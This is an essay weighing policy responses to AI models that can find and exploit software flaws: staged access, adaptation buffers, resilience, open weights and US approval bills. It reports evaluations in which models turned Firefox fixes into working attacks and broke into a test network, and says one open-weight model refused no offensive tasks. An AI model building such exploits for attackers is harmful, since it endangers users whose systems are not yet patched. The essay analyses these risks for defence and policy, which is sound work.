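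Finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches their computers, and this delay is the best argument against relying on a head start. Open-source developers often publish a fix before they send out the update that contains it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. If AI helps defenders publish far more fixes, attackers would have far more clues about flaws that users' computers still contain.

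Defenders can reply that the flaws exist whether or not anyone fixes them, and that developers can shorten the delay. Users are eventually protected by an update even if it comes late, but keeping a flaw secret protects them only until someone else finds it.

A second difficulty is that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in September. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target, but a hospital can't let an agent change its systems without checking that they will still work. Early access to a model gives the hospital's suppliers more time to do these checks, but doesn't remove the need for them.

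The early results are mixed. Software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate by November, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders may have used their head start well, but attackers may also have needed time to adopt the new models. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The two reports can both be true if attackers were using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by other means.

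### Using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long. As training gets cheaper, stopping the spread would require governments to control more and more people's use of ordinary computers, which Toner considers both unrealistic and authoritarian. She proposes using the time between the first sign of a new capability at the frontier and its wide availability, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare for everybody having it.

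*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what such preparation might involve. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For computer intrusions, prosecuting attackers discourages attempts, updating software makes them less likely to succeed, and keeping good backups limits the damage. These three responses correspond to three factors in the previous section's chain for estimating harm.

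The buffer may be too short. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A browser maker can send out an update in days, but a hospital may need years to replace a scanner that runs on old software, and protection against a new pathogen may take longer still.

Toner's argument partly holds despite this objection. Five months is enough to fix the most serious flaws in widely used software, though not to replace every scanner. If restrictions can't hold for years either, the slow work has to start before anyone demonstrates the capability. The buffer also begins only when outsiders learn that a capability exists, so a developer that tests a model privately for six months before announcing it has used up time that everyone else could have had. AISI's tests are useful because the public learns from them what the leading models can do while open-weight models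 are still behind.

### Resilience over restriction

Others would rely less on timing and more on making institutions hard to damage, whichever models people have. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect models to keep improving quickly but think the effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, so they want institutions reformed. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who can have powerful models is hard to enforce and leaves everyone depending on a few developers' security.

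Attackers' behaviour supports this view. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in November that the danger came from flaws that organisations had tolerated for far too long, not from new kinds of attack. Later that month, the agency blamed the rise in AI-assisted attacks largely on freely available hacking tools combined with cheap open-weight models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. An organisation that keeps its software up to date and protects its passwords is safer from all of these attackers. A rule about new models would not affect the models that attackers already have.

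Zero Energy is the strongest evidence against relying on resilience alone. AISI built it to follow many of the practices that the NCSC recommends, and the two Astra models broke into it every time. An ordinary company that finally adopted the recommended practices might still not be safe. However, nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, and detecting intruders is a large part of resilience. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, which would have given an alert security team some time to notice. As with the re-test of RAND's challenges, nobody yet knows how much difference active defenders would make.

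The premise that organisations change slowly creates another difficulty, because organisations' defences would also improve slowly, while a lone attacker can adopt a new model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably answer that this is why reform is urgent. It is also a reason to want both resilience and a delay, since a six-month delay helps a slow organisation more than a quick one.

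### Open access and the concentration of power

The case for open access starts from a different danger, that a few companies will control a technology everyone needs. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness prevents this concentration of power and lets more people benefit. Meta was then the best-known publisher of open-weight models. Zuckerberg also expected that large institutions with plenty of computing power could keep small bad actors in check if both had access to similar models.

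AISI, which spends much of its time studying the dangers, also lists benefits of open weights. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and work on it together, and outsiders can do safety research that closed models don't allow. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to another company can run an open-weight model in its own building.

Staged access illustrates the concern about concentration. Anthropic chose about 200 organisations, and a small software company that was not among them had to wait while larger competitors secured their products. Anthropic partly accepts this concern and suggests that an independent body might eventually be a better home for large projects of this kind. It also lets open-source maintainers apply for access. But somebody still has to decide who counts as a defender, and those left out have no say in the decision.

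The main argument against open access is that nobody can revoke it. Z.ai, for example, can't tighten the safeguards on copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. The safeguards on open-weight models are also often weak at release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

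Security researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws in October 2026 that people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, reconsiders his position and takes that month as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He is less sure that this has led to new harm. He considers a large cryptocurrency theft at the end of the month weak evidence, because that industry has always had thefts, and he sees the strain on security incident responders as a sign that the system is working.

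Supporters of openness can add that defenders also use these models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. This argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Developers can fix a software flaw within days of a model finding it, and the same model can help write the fix. There is no comparable fix for a new virus. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, favour publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws and oppose publishing one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. In practice, general-purpose models tend to get better at both tasks.

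### Proposals for approval before release

In the United States, companies still decide for themselves when a model is ready. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law as of 4 December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

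An approval rule would give the public a say in decisions like Anthropic's in April. It would also give the government some control over when an adaptation buffer begins, since both models that broke into Zero Energy are American. The government would have less control over when the buffer ends, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro come from Chinese companies and American regulators can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If approval took months, the best publicly available model might for a time be one with no effective safeguards.

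Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, by then anyone will be able to download a model as capable in that field as the best closed models released almost a year after the law passed.
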